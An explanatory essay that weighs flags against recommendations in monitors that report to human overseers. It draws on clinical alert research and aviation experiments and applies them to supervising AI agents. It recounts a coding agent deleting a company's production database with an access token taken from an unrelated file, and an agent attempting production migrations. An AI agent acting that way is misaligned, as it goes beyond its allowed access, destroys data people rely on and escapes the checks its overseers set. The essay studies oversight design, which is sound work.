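# Should AI monitors flag concerns or recommend actions to human overseers?

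## What a monitor can say, and how an overseer can go wrong

An AI monitor watches the work of a person or another AI system and reports problems to a human overseer, who has the authority to decide what to do. Hospitals have used simple monitors for decades, such as software that checks each prescription a doctor enters. Companies now use monitors to watch AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Someone watches how the system runs and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. Warning software is an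 optional part of this scheme. Anyone who adds it has to decide how far it should go in each case, from reporting only that something looks wrong to telling the overseer what to do, or even acting without the overseer.

### One deletion, six messages

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database, which held live customer data, of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. It used an access token from an unrelated file and sent one command to the cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and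 needed no confirmation.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The token gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway's programming interface ran any authenticated deletion immediately, with no undo, although the dashboard for human customers already had a 48-hour grace period for the same action. Railway recovered the data and extended the grace period to the programming interface. Other companies have had similar cases. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, for example, includes an agent that attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

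Suppose a monitor had seen the agent's command before it reached Railway. Its message could have taken any of six forms.

| Form | What the overseer receives | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log entry | Nothing at the time; a line in a file records the command, the volume and the token | The deletion runs |
| Bare flag | "Possible problem with the agent's next command." | The agent waits |
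| Flag with its reason | "The agent is about to delete a volume. Its task concerns staging, but this volume serves the production database." | The agent waits |
| Flag with a suggested action | The same text, plus "Refuse the command and revoke the token." | The agent waits |
| Action unless vetoed | "The monitor will refuse this command and revoke the token in 60 seconds unless you cancel." | The monitor refuses the command |
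| Automatic block | "The monitor stopped a command to delete the production volume." | The block stands |

A flag may or may not give a reason, but it proposes no action. A message that names an action for the overseer to take is a recommendation. The table assumes that the agent pauses for both kinds of flag and for the recommendation, so each becomes a permission prompt, a request that a human approve one action before it runs. A flag can also arrive while the agent keeps working, but nine seconds would have given the overseer little time to read it.

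Designers need to distinguish the veto in the table from Railway's 48-hour window, which lets a human cancel a deletion that otherwise goes ahead by default. An inattentive overseer would lose the database under Railway's arrangement, but some of the agent's working time under the veto.

Real products mix the forms. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and risky) that blocks risky commands without asking the user. If the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. This is an example of escalation, in which an AI system passes a decision or a concern to a human.

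All six messages reach an overseer who has not yet decided anything. A critique comes later and comments on a decision the overseer has already drafted or made. Suppose the developer has typed an approval with the note "old staging volume, fine to remove", and the monitor replies that the volume serves production. This critique gives the same facts as the flag with its reason, but the developer now has their own view to compare them with, and perhaps to defend.

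### Where each form falls among the stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The silent log entry automates only the gathering. Both flags also automate analysis, since the monitor has compared the command with the task and found a mismatch. The bare flag leaves out that comparison, so the overseer has to repeat it. A suggested action automates part of the choice. The veto and the block also automate carrying it out.

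A designer can set the degree of automation separately at each stage, so a flag can be based on very thorough analysis and still leave the choice entirely to the overseer. Parasuraman and colleagues gave a ten-level scale for automating the choice and execution of actions. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries that option out if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. The suggested action in the table is at level 4, or at level 5 if one click both accepts and executes it. The veto is at level 6 and the block is at level 7.

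Describing a risk can be almost the same as recommending an action. If the overseer can only approve or refuse, a message that the volume serves the production database all but recommends refusal. The distinction matters more when the overseer has several reasonable responses. A doctor whose prescription triggers a dose warning can drop the drug, lower the dose, or keep the dose and watch the patient. A warning that names one of these options includes a recommendation that a description of the risk alone would not.

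### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A hit is a warning about a dangerous action, a false alarm is a warning about a safe one, and a miss is a dangerous action that gets no warning. A monitor's positive predictive value is the share of its warnings that are hits. It depends on the monitor's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are.

Take an agent for which 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, under a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 actions:

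- 100 actions are dangerous, of which the monitor catches 90 and misses 10.
- 99,900 actions are safe, of which the monitor wrongly flags 4,995.

The overseer therefore receives 5,085 alerts, and 90 of them are real. That is a positive predictive value of just under 1.8%, or about 56 alerts for each true one. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangers that the monitor catches and *f* the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags, then

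positive predictive value = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the monitor caught every danger, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to about 2.0%, because the 4,995 false alarms would remain. Halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% instead would raise the share to about 3.5%. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one safe action in 1,100.

By contrast, only 10 of the 94,915 actions that pass without an alert are dangerous, or roughly one in 9,500. An overseer who goes by experience will learn to dismiss this monitor's alerts and trust its silence, and will be right nearly every time in both cases. But the exceptions are the 100 dangerous actions, 90 of which triggered alerts and 10 of which did not.

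Designers can adjust how readily a monitor issues alerts. *On the alert*, a paper from a European workshop on prescribing software, notes that too many alerts distract prescribers, while too few may leave harms unnoticed. The workshop listed several questions that still need research, including the best balance between sensitivity (the share of real dangers caught, 90% in the example) and specificity (the share of safe cases left alone, 95%).

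### Good and bad overrides

An override is the overseer's decision not to do what an alert or recommendation calls for. Its merit depends on whether the warning was right, so assessing it requires judging both the warning and the response. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, evaluated the clinical appropriateness of both for medication alerts. Combining the two judgements gives four outcomes, shown here for a monitor that warns against deleting a volume.

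| | Overseer follows the warning | Overseer overrides the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning is right** | Correct: the production database survives | Harmful override: the deletion destroys live data |
| **Warning is wrong** | Needless compliance: an unused volume stays and the agent's task stalls | Justified override: the clean-up goes ahead |

Override quality is how well overseers reject wrong warnings while acting on right ones. The share of alerts they override is a poor measure of it. With the monitor from the example, a developer who dismisses every alert unread is right about more than 98% of them, but lets through all 90 of the dangers that the monitor caught. A developer who obeys every alert stops those 90 dangers, but also 4,995 harmless actions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, quote a range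 of 49% to 96% for the share of alerts that clinicians override. For the same reason, these rates do not by themselves show that clinicians are careless, and the paper notes that they often have good reason to override.

Sorting overrides into good and bad takes work. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers studies in which researchers wrote criteria for each type of alert, and groups of physicians, pharmacists and nurses then checked the prescriber's stated reason against the patient's chart and the guidelines. Acceptable reasons for overriding a dose alert included that the patient had already tolerated the drug, or that the prescriber would adjust the dose or monitor the patient. A prescriber who promises to adjust the dose or monitor the patient has taken the warning seriously, although the record shows an override. Any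 flag has the same ambiguity because it names no action to follow, so for flags, "follows" in the table has to mean that the overseer treats the problem as real.

### Four ways to fail

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. A monitor's message can provide the knowledge and the buttons under it can provide the power, but a long enough run of messages can weaken the overseer's self-control and motivation.

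Alert fatigue is falling responsiveness to alerts as a person receives more of them. For example, a developer who has approved forty harmless deletions in one morning approves the forty-first without reading it, and it deletes the production volume. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts take up so much time and energy that clinicians may ignore relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that might cause it. Under cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have time or attention to sort. Under desensitisation, people respond less to a particular alert the more often they see it, even when their workload is light. Overload can be addressed by cutting uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or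 changing how they look.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine was silent. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, treat it as over-reliance, in which the machine's cue takes the place of the person's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error:

- An error of commission follows a false alarm. A doctor withholds a drug that the patient needs and could safely take, because an alert wrongly warned against it.
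- An error of omission follows a miss. A doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously, because no alert appeared.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. For example, a developer who used to read every change an agent made might read only one in twenty after three weeks without finding a mistake, even though the agent makes mistakes as often as before. Complacency differs from automation bias in that it is a habit of checking too little, which can exist before anything has gone wrong. It can lead to errors of omission. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says the danger is highest for people who use a generally reliable system while handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

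Alert fatigue makes people too slow to act on warnings, and errors of commission come from acting on them too readily, so a design change meant to reduce one problem can worsen the other. For example, if software requires a typed reason for every override, some overseers may stop to think about a true warning, but others may obey a false one to avoid the typing.

### Why so much of the evidence is medical

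Clinicians respond to very large numbers of computer warnings, and both the warnings and the responses are recorded. Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts, which 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years. Prescribing software also tends to require a definite response. In the simulated system that Lyell and colleagues built, the prescriber had to remove the drug or give a reason for overriding the alert, and could open a drug reference from the alert to check the warning. Reviewers can later check the patient's chart to judge whether the warning was right.

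These records don't distinguish a clinician who thought hard about an alert and rightly rejected it from one who never read it. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts an alert as answered only if the clinician did something substantive, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. It counts acknowledging, deferring or dismissing an alert as no response.

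A person supervising an AI agent also differs from a clinician answering an alert, who wrote the order and knows the patient. The supervisor did not write the agent's command and may not know what it was for. As Abdelwahab puts it, a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. So the supervisor has to work out the purpose of an action before judging it. If the work is too difficult for a human to judge unaided, the supervisor needs methods known as scalable oversight.

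The other difference is that an agent, unlike a patient's body, may try another route when one fails. When the PocketOS agent's credentials stopped working, for example, it picked up a token from elsewhere. Agents also work fast and take many steps. Gaube and colleagues add that greater autonomy creates new kinds of anomaly and that a model's effectiveness can change over time, so an overseer's sense of when to worry may become outdated. Clinical evidence is probably a better guide to how well people stay attentive under many alerts than to how well they can judge an agent's work.

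### Four positions

Designers and researchers disagree about what a monitor should do. Some think it should describe the problem and leave the decision to the overseer, who then has to think the matter through. Others think it should recommend an action, because an overseer with little time or expertise may see the problem and still not know what to do. Those who favour critique want the human to decide first and the monitor to comment afterwards, so that it can catch mistakes without steering the judgement from the start. A fourth group thinks the monitor should act by itself and rarely ask the human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, is an example of this position and justifies the change partly by noting that manual approval can become a habit.

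## The case for describing the problem and leaving the decision to the human

Designers who want monitors only to describe problems assume that every monitor is sometimes wrong. An overseer who accepts a wrong recommendation takes a wrong action, but one who believes a wrong description must still choose an action before the error can cause harm, and may notice facts that don't fit the description while choosing.

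Suppose the monitor in the PocketOS example had mistaken an old staging volume for the production one. A developer told to "Refuse the command and revoke the token" could comply without looking at the volume. If the monitor instead reported "This volume serves the production database," the developer would have a claim to check, and might remember moving the database to another volume the month before.

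An overseer can also check a description more directly, by comparing it with the actual situation. To check a recommendation, they first have to work out what situation would justify the proposed action, and then whether that situation exists. Supporters add that people who regularly choose actions themselves maintain a better understanding of what is happening, and so cope better when the automation fails.

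### Pilots with a wrong aid

Ice can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it, so a pilot who is wrong about where the ice is can make the stall worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used this problem to compare descriptions with recommendations. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display telling the pilot how to respond. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, reports that each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced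 the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. The displays were right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than the group with no aid, and Sarter and Schroeder found that the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, about 18% with accurate information and about 89% with inaccurate information. They do not separate these rates by display, so the figures show how much a wrong aid increased stalls but not how much worse the command display was.

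If those rates applied to every approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled on about 39% of approaches, compared with 30% for pilots with no aid. So the experiment is at least as strong as evidence against unreliable aids as it is for status displays. Pilots with a wrong status display also did worse than the unaided group, so a false description misled them too.

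One likely reason is that they had little to check it against. When Bragg and colleagues surveyed pilots at regional airlines, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But a pilot cannot always see the tailplane. A description lets overseers judge the situation for themselves, but they need some other evidence to do so.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. Bragg and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, thought a command display might be better when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if the advice is sometimes wrong. They favoured a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. A monitor that pauses an AI agent before a risky command gives its overseer some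 time to decide.

A description can also include the monitor's confidence. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half the pilots saw a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence, and they had significantly fewer icing-related stalls than the half who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The updated measure may have made the difference because overall reliability is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular message.

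### Two wordings of one prediction

The icing displays differed in content, since one gave a location and the other a response. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) worded a single prediction in two ways.

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. In an online experiment, each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to send either medical help or the police. Participants were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

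A baseline group decided without AI. The other four groups saw the output of either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained the biased version on 2,000 short example sentences, which was enough to make it suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation to call for either police or medical help, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag if the model favoured the police, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", with no reason given, and saw no flag if it favoured medical help.

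Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men, but with biased recommendations both groups did. Adam and colleagues reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and higher numbers mean higher odds of a police call. With biased recommendations, the odds ratio among clinicians was 1.54 for African-American men compared with white men, and 1.49 for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among non-experts the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. All four were statistically significant, so clinical experience gave no clear protection. With biased flags, the four ratios ranged from 0.79 to 1.12, and none was significant.

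The researchers also estimated how strongly people followed the model when it favoured calling the police. The table gives odds ratios for calling the police in those cases, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Message and model | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
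| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of such cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to about 54%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise it to about 40%.

Adam and colleagues take these results as evidence that flags leave people enough leeway to correct for a model's mistakes. The clinicians' results support this best, because the clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's. However, the confidence intervals for those two results overlap, and the difference is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance in a rough test based on them. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model's flags implied. If so, the clinicians were reacting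 to the number of flags and may not have seen what was wrong with any particular flag.

Non-experts did not respond significantly to flags from either model. They avoided the biased model's errors but made no measurable use of the unbiased one. The experiment cannot show whether flags led to better decisions overall, because the researchers measured agreement with the model and disparities between groups, and did not score each choice as right or wrong.

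### Crossing from analysis to choice

Supporters of description can also appeal to older research on the stages of automation. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. People with more automation tended to perform better while it worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34).

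Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed the situation with automation that also chose or carried out an action. One was Sarter and Schroeder's. In another, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared decision aids that gave people status information with aids that gave them a recommendation. In a third, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) measured how accurately people made decisions with an automated aid. Across the six, the benefit while the automation worked rose to +0.68 and the harm after a breakdown grew to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that if a breakdown would be a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They suggest that choosing actions themselves helps people keep track of the situation.

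The figure of −0.90 describes people whose automation had stopped working altogether, so it supports flags less strongly than it seems to. A person whose monitor goes silent knows less than usual but isn't following bad advice, which is a different kind of failure. Judging by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and neither was among the three named above.

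Onnasch and colleagues counted errors from following wrong advice separately, as loss of situation awareness. The trend across experiments was weaker for this measure, at −0.29. Of the 11 experiments with relevant data, five found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The overall trend still favours keeping people involved in the choice, but much less decisively.

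Jamieson and Skraaning call the meta-analysis's criteria for selecting experiments reasonable, but they doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system, because they consider the behaviour of such systems essentially unpredictable. They would rather base design principles on observations of complex workplaces. For a company deploying an AI monitor, that would mean testing both kinds of message on its own overseers instead of relying on an average from laboratory tasks.

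### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

A flag usually reports one conclusion, which an overseer can accept as uncritically as a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a form of support that leaves more of the judgement to the human. He criticises a common approach in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In that approach, the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend".

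Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The person picks a hypothesis and asks the system for evidence for and against it. The system can also rule out unlikely options, suggest new hypotheses, or show what favours one hypothesis over another. It doesn't have to recommend anything, and the person controls which possibilities to explore. In the deletion example, the developer might ask about the hypothesis that this is an old staging volume. The monitor could reply that the volume's name contains "staging", which supports the hypothesis, and that a live application connected to the volume an hour ago, which counts against the hypothesis.

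Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this on a statistical measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the standard definition is

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)].

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a volume is 5 times as likely to have "staging" in its name if it is a staging volume, and 20 times as likely to have a recent live connection if it is not. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are about +0.7 and −1.3. If the two clues are independent, the weights add up to −0.6, which divides the odds that it is a staging volume by about four. A developer who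 sees both weights can still discount one of them, perhaps because a colleague was testing the connection that morning.

In behavioural experiments, Le and colleagues compared this method with a system that gave recommendations and with one that gave only explanations. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people in either other group. This supports the case for description more directly than the hotline experiment does, because Le and colleagues measured the accuracy of the decisions. However, people who saw the evidence were slightly more likely than those given recommendations to under-rely on the AI, failing to use its help when they should have.

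Later work has applied the idea to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows which features of a skin image count for and against each of several diagnoses, so that users can examine their own suspicion first. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* draws on evaluative AI in a longitudinal clinical case study. It acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It argues that the approach best suits experts who are accountable for consequential decisions and have time to explore the options. An overseer who must answer hundreds of permission prompts a day may be accountable, but is unlikely to have the time.

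### Hints, simulations and ignored flags

Critics can object that a flag for "risk of violence" is effectively a recommendation. Participants in the hotline experiment were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent, so anyone who accepted the flag knew what to do next. An organisation's rules can also turn a monitor's description into an instruction. Adam and colleagues note that some systems for deciding on release before trial convert risk scores into recommended actions.

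The objection undermines any claim that participants who received flags had a more open choice than those who received recommendations. But it doesn't explain why the two groups behaved differently. Both messages implied the same action, so the wording seems to have affected how readily people took it.

The size of that effect is also uncertain because the recommendation groups received more messages. When the model favoured medical help, they read explicit advice to send it, while the flag groups saw nothing. Some of the stronger adherence to recommendations may come from those additional messages, which would have discouraged police calls in those cases. An experiment could separate the effect of the extra messages from the effect of wording advice as a recommendation by giving the flag groups an equally explicit message, such as "our model found no sign of violence".

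The evidence also comes from short simulations. Adam and colleagues' participants made eight decisions about fictitious callers, so bad choices harmed nobody. The icing experiment had nine pilots per group and an aid that was wrong 30% of the time, so the pilots met far more errors than they would with a mature safety system. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. There is little field evidence on mental health crises, the hotline's subject. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing mental health crises*, a review that also covers health care, found only eight articles to include. It reports that health care staff mainly used such systems to communicate with each other and prepare for risky encounters, whereas the police mostly used screening tools to support on-the-spot decisions.

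Simulations have an advantage because researchers can make the monitor wrong on purpose and assign people to messages at random. The hotline experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the presentation can alter people's immediate response. It provides little evidence about whether a flag would still prompt thought after several months, or whether staff would learn to treat it as an order.

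Finally, an overseer can ignore a flag, which helps when the monitor is wrong but hurts when it is right. The results from the non-experts suggest that both can occur together. Le and colleagues' finding on under-reliance is consistent with this, though the effect was small and overall accuracy still improved. The objection is most serious when the overseer doesn't know enough to make a decision from a description. An experienced engineer who reads that a volume serves production will probably know how to check this and what to do if it is true. A new employee may know neither, and may approve the command simply because the agent seems to need it.

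Making the agent wait for an answer, as in the deletion example, protects against an overseer who does nothing, but not against one who clicks "approve" without reading. The hotline experiment does not show how people treat a flag they must respond to before they can finish their work, because participants had to choose between medical help and the police on every call, flagged or not.

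## The case for recommending an action

Supporters of recommendations worry that an overseer may believe a warning but do nothing useful about it. In the deletion example, anyone who reads that the volume serves production can guess that the agent should not delete it. But the overseer may not realize that the agent still holds the access token and could use it to try something else after a refusal. The message "Refuse the command and revoke the token" includes that second step, which an overseer given only a flag would have to think of.

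The argument also applies to experts. A doctor with a full waiting room may know how to treat a high risk of heart disease, but read a software-generated note about it, turn to the patient's complaint and forget the risk. If the note recommends a treatment, the doctor only has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The people who wrote the software's rules also had time to read the guidelines and argue about exceptions, which the doctor can't do during an appointment.

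Some clinicians want AI systems to recommend actions. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, surveyed 19 physicians at a children's hospital about AI support for treating severe injuries, and 17 wanted the system to name the interventions it recommended. In later interviews, one physician said a label of "medium risk" would leave them wondering "is it recommended, or is it not?"

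### Reminders that name a treatment

The most direct support comes from clinical trials. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials of tools that use a patient's details to produce advice for the clinician. The trials covered about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients, and the tools significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. The researchers then tested 15 features that earlier writers had thought important, to see which ones distinguished the successes from the failures.

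One feature was whether the system recommended an action or only gave an assessment. "Patient is at high risk of coronary artery disease" is an assessment, much like a flag. Adding "recommend initiation of beta blocker therapy" makes it a recommendation. Systems that gave recommendations had a success rate 35 percentage points higher (confidence interval 8 to 58) than systems that gave only assessments.

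Some features tend to occur together, so Kawamoto and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each feature is associated with success when the others stay the same. Four features independently predicted success:

- The system gave its advice automatically, as part of the clinician's normal work (P < 0.00001).
- It gave recommendations rather than just assessments (P = 0.0187).
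- It gave the advice at the time and place of the decision (P = 0.0263).
- A computer generated the advice (P = 0.0294).

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. By subtraction, a little under half of the systems that lacked at least one feature did so.

Kawamoto and colleagues think these features work by saving clinicians effort in getting the advice or acting on it. Of the systems that delivered advice automatically, 75% succeeded, compared with none of those whose advice clinicians had to seek out. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, say low uptake by clinicians may be one reason such systems often fail to change the outcomes they target.

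An AI monitor that issues permission prompts already has three of the four features, because it is computer-based, interrupts the overseer, and does so at the moment of decision. Its designer still has to choose whether it should recommend an action, so the finding on recommendations seems directly relevant.

### What a comparison across trials can show

However, nobody randomly assigned the 70 systems to give recommendations or assessments. A typical trial randomly assigns clinicians or patients to a decision support system or to usual care, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the system worked, but not that its recommendations were the reason. Developers who wrote recommendations may also have picked simpler problems, with guidelines that most doctors accept, or worked harder on their software. A regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers recorded.

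Improved practice largely means that clinicians did what the system's designers considered good care. It does not show whether clinicians rejected wrong advice or whether patients benefited. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) cites six reviews in which computerised systems improved the process of care in 52–64% of studies, but improved patients' health in only 15–31% of the studies that measured it. Trials of kidney-injury alerts have examined this gap more closely.

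Roshanov and colleagues also object to the statistics. The earlier review had only 23 failures among 71 comparisons, too few to separate the effects of 15 features reliably. By a common rule of thumb, the analysis needed ten failures per feature, or 150 in all, which would take about 460 trials at the same failure rate. With less data, some features are likely to look important by luck. Even if none of the 15 mattered, testing each at P < 0.05 would still produce nearly one false finding on average. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to about 0.003, and only automatic delivery meets that threshold.

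Some trials in the earlier review compared two versions of the same system, which is a better test. Kawamoto and colleagues report that making recommendations more specific or wording critiques more strongly left their effectiveness largely unchanged. So adding more detail to a recommendation may not help, even if naming an action does.

Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 trials, of which 58% showed an improvement. Their main model tested six factors, which did not include whether a system gave recommendations, and none of the 17 other factors they screened was significant. But they included only systems that gave advice, and excluded those that only summarised patient information, so they had little to compare recommendations with. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the earlier finding. They do count against two of the other three predictors, automatic delivery and advice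 at the time of care, because neither predicted success. Automatic delivery was by far the strongest result in the earlier review, so the failure to replicate it is a reason to doubt the weaker result for recommendations as well.

Requiring a reason for overriding advice was the strongest predictor of success in the larger analysis. It multiplied the odds of success by about 11, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial that shows the danger of such pressure. An alert warned prescribers against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that interacts with it. To proceed, they had to confirm that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contact the pharmacist. Prescribers who saw the alert did not go ahead with the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in a control group, where pharmacists phoned to recommend stopping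 the combination. The alert increased compliance, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

### Twelve patients and a countdown clock

A better test would show the same people the same kind of information with and without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues did this in an online experiment with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US hospital systems. Each participant listened to reports on 12 patients, adapted from real cases at a children's hospital, and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports averaged about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish their answers.

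For three patients, participants had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal values. For the remaining six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation about each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They excluded one participant who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

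Participants were more likely to decide correctly with information and a recommendation than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone produced a smaller improvement that could easily be chance (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison of the two displays was not significant (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14, P = 0.15), so adding the recommendation may have helped a good deal or not at all.

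Another reason for caution is that participants chose about four in five final answers before the recommendation appeared. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they had already answered and moved on. In another 194, they had already chosen the answer they kept. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct.

| Support | Final answer chosen during the report | Final answer chosen afterwards |
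|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

Both displays offered the same kind of information until the report ended, but the answers people settled on during the report were right nine percentage points more often in the recommendation condition. The recommendation cannot have produced those answers, though it could have encouraged people to keep them. It may also have raised the 64% slightly by leading some people to correct early mistakes, which moved their answers to the right-hand column, but people made only 16 such corrections. The gap between the two displays was three points among the later answers, where the recommendation had its best chance to help.

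Mastrianni and colleagues also found no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with wrong ones. This is reassuring about automation bias, but correct advice should have helped more if its content had driven the improvement. The researchers suggest that a conflicting recommendation made people reconsider. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation was useful "because it forces me to stop and think". If that is how the recommendations helped, a well-placed question might have worked just as well.

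### A few seconds to avoid a collision

Some decisions leave no time to compare options. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist* explains that the system gives a general warning, then a more urgent and specific alert. The first is called a traffic advisory. The second, a resolution advisory, is a command such as "climb" or "level off". IATA's guidance for airlines, *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, directs pilots to follow the command even if air traffic control has instructed them otherwise.

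A command can also coordinate people's actions, which a description cannot do. If two pilots learned only that they were on a collision course, both might climb. TCAS can give them compatible commands, such as one to climb and the other to descend. Two engineers responding to the same misbehaving AI agent could have a similar problem if one began restoring a database while the other was still shutting down the servers.

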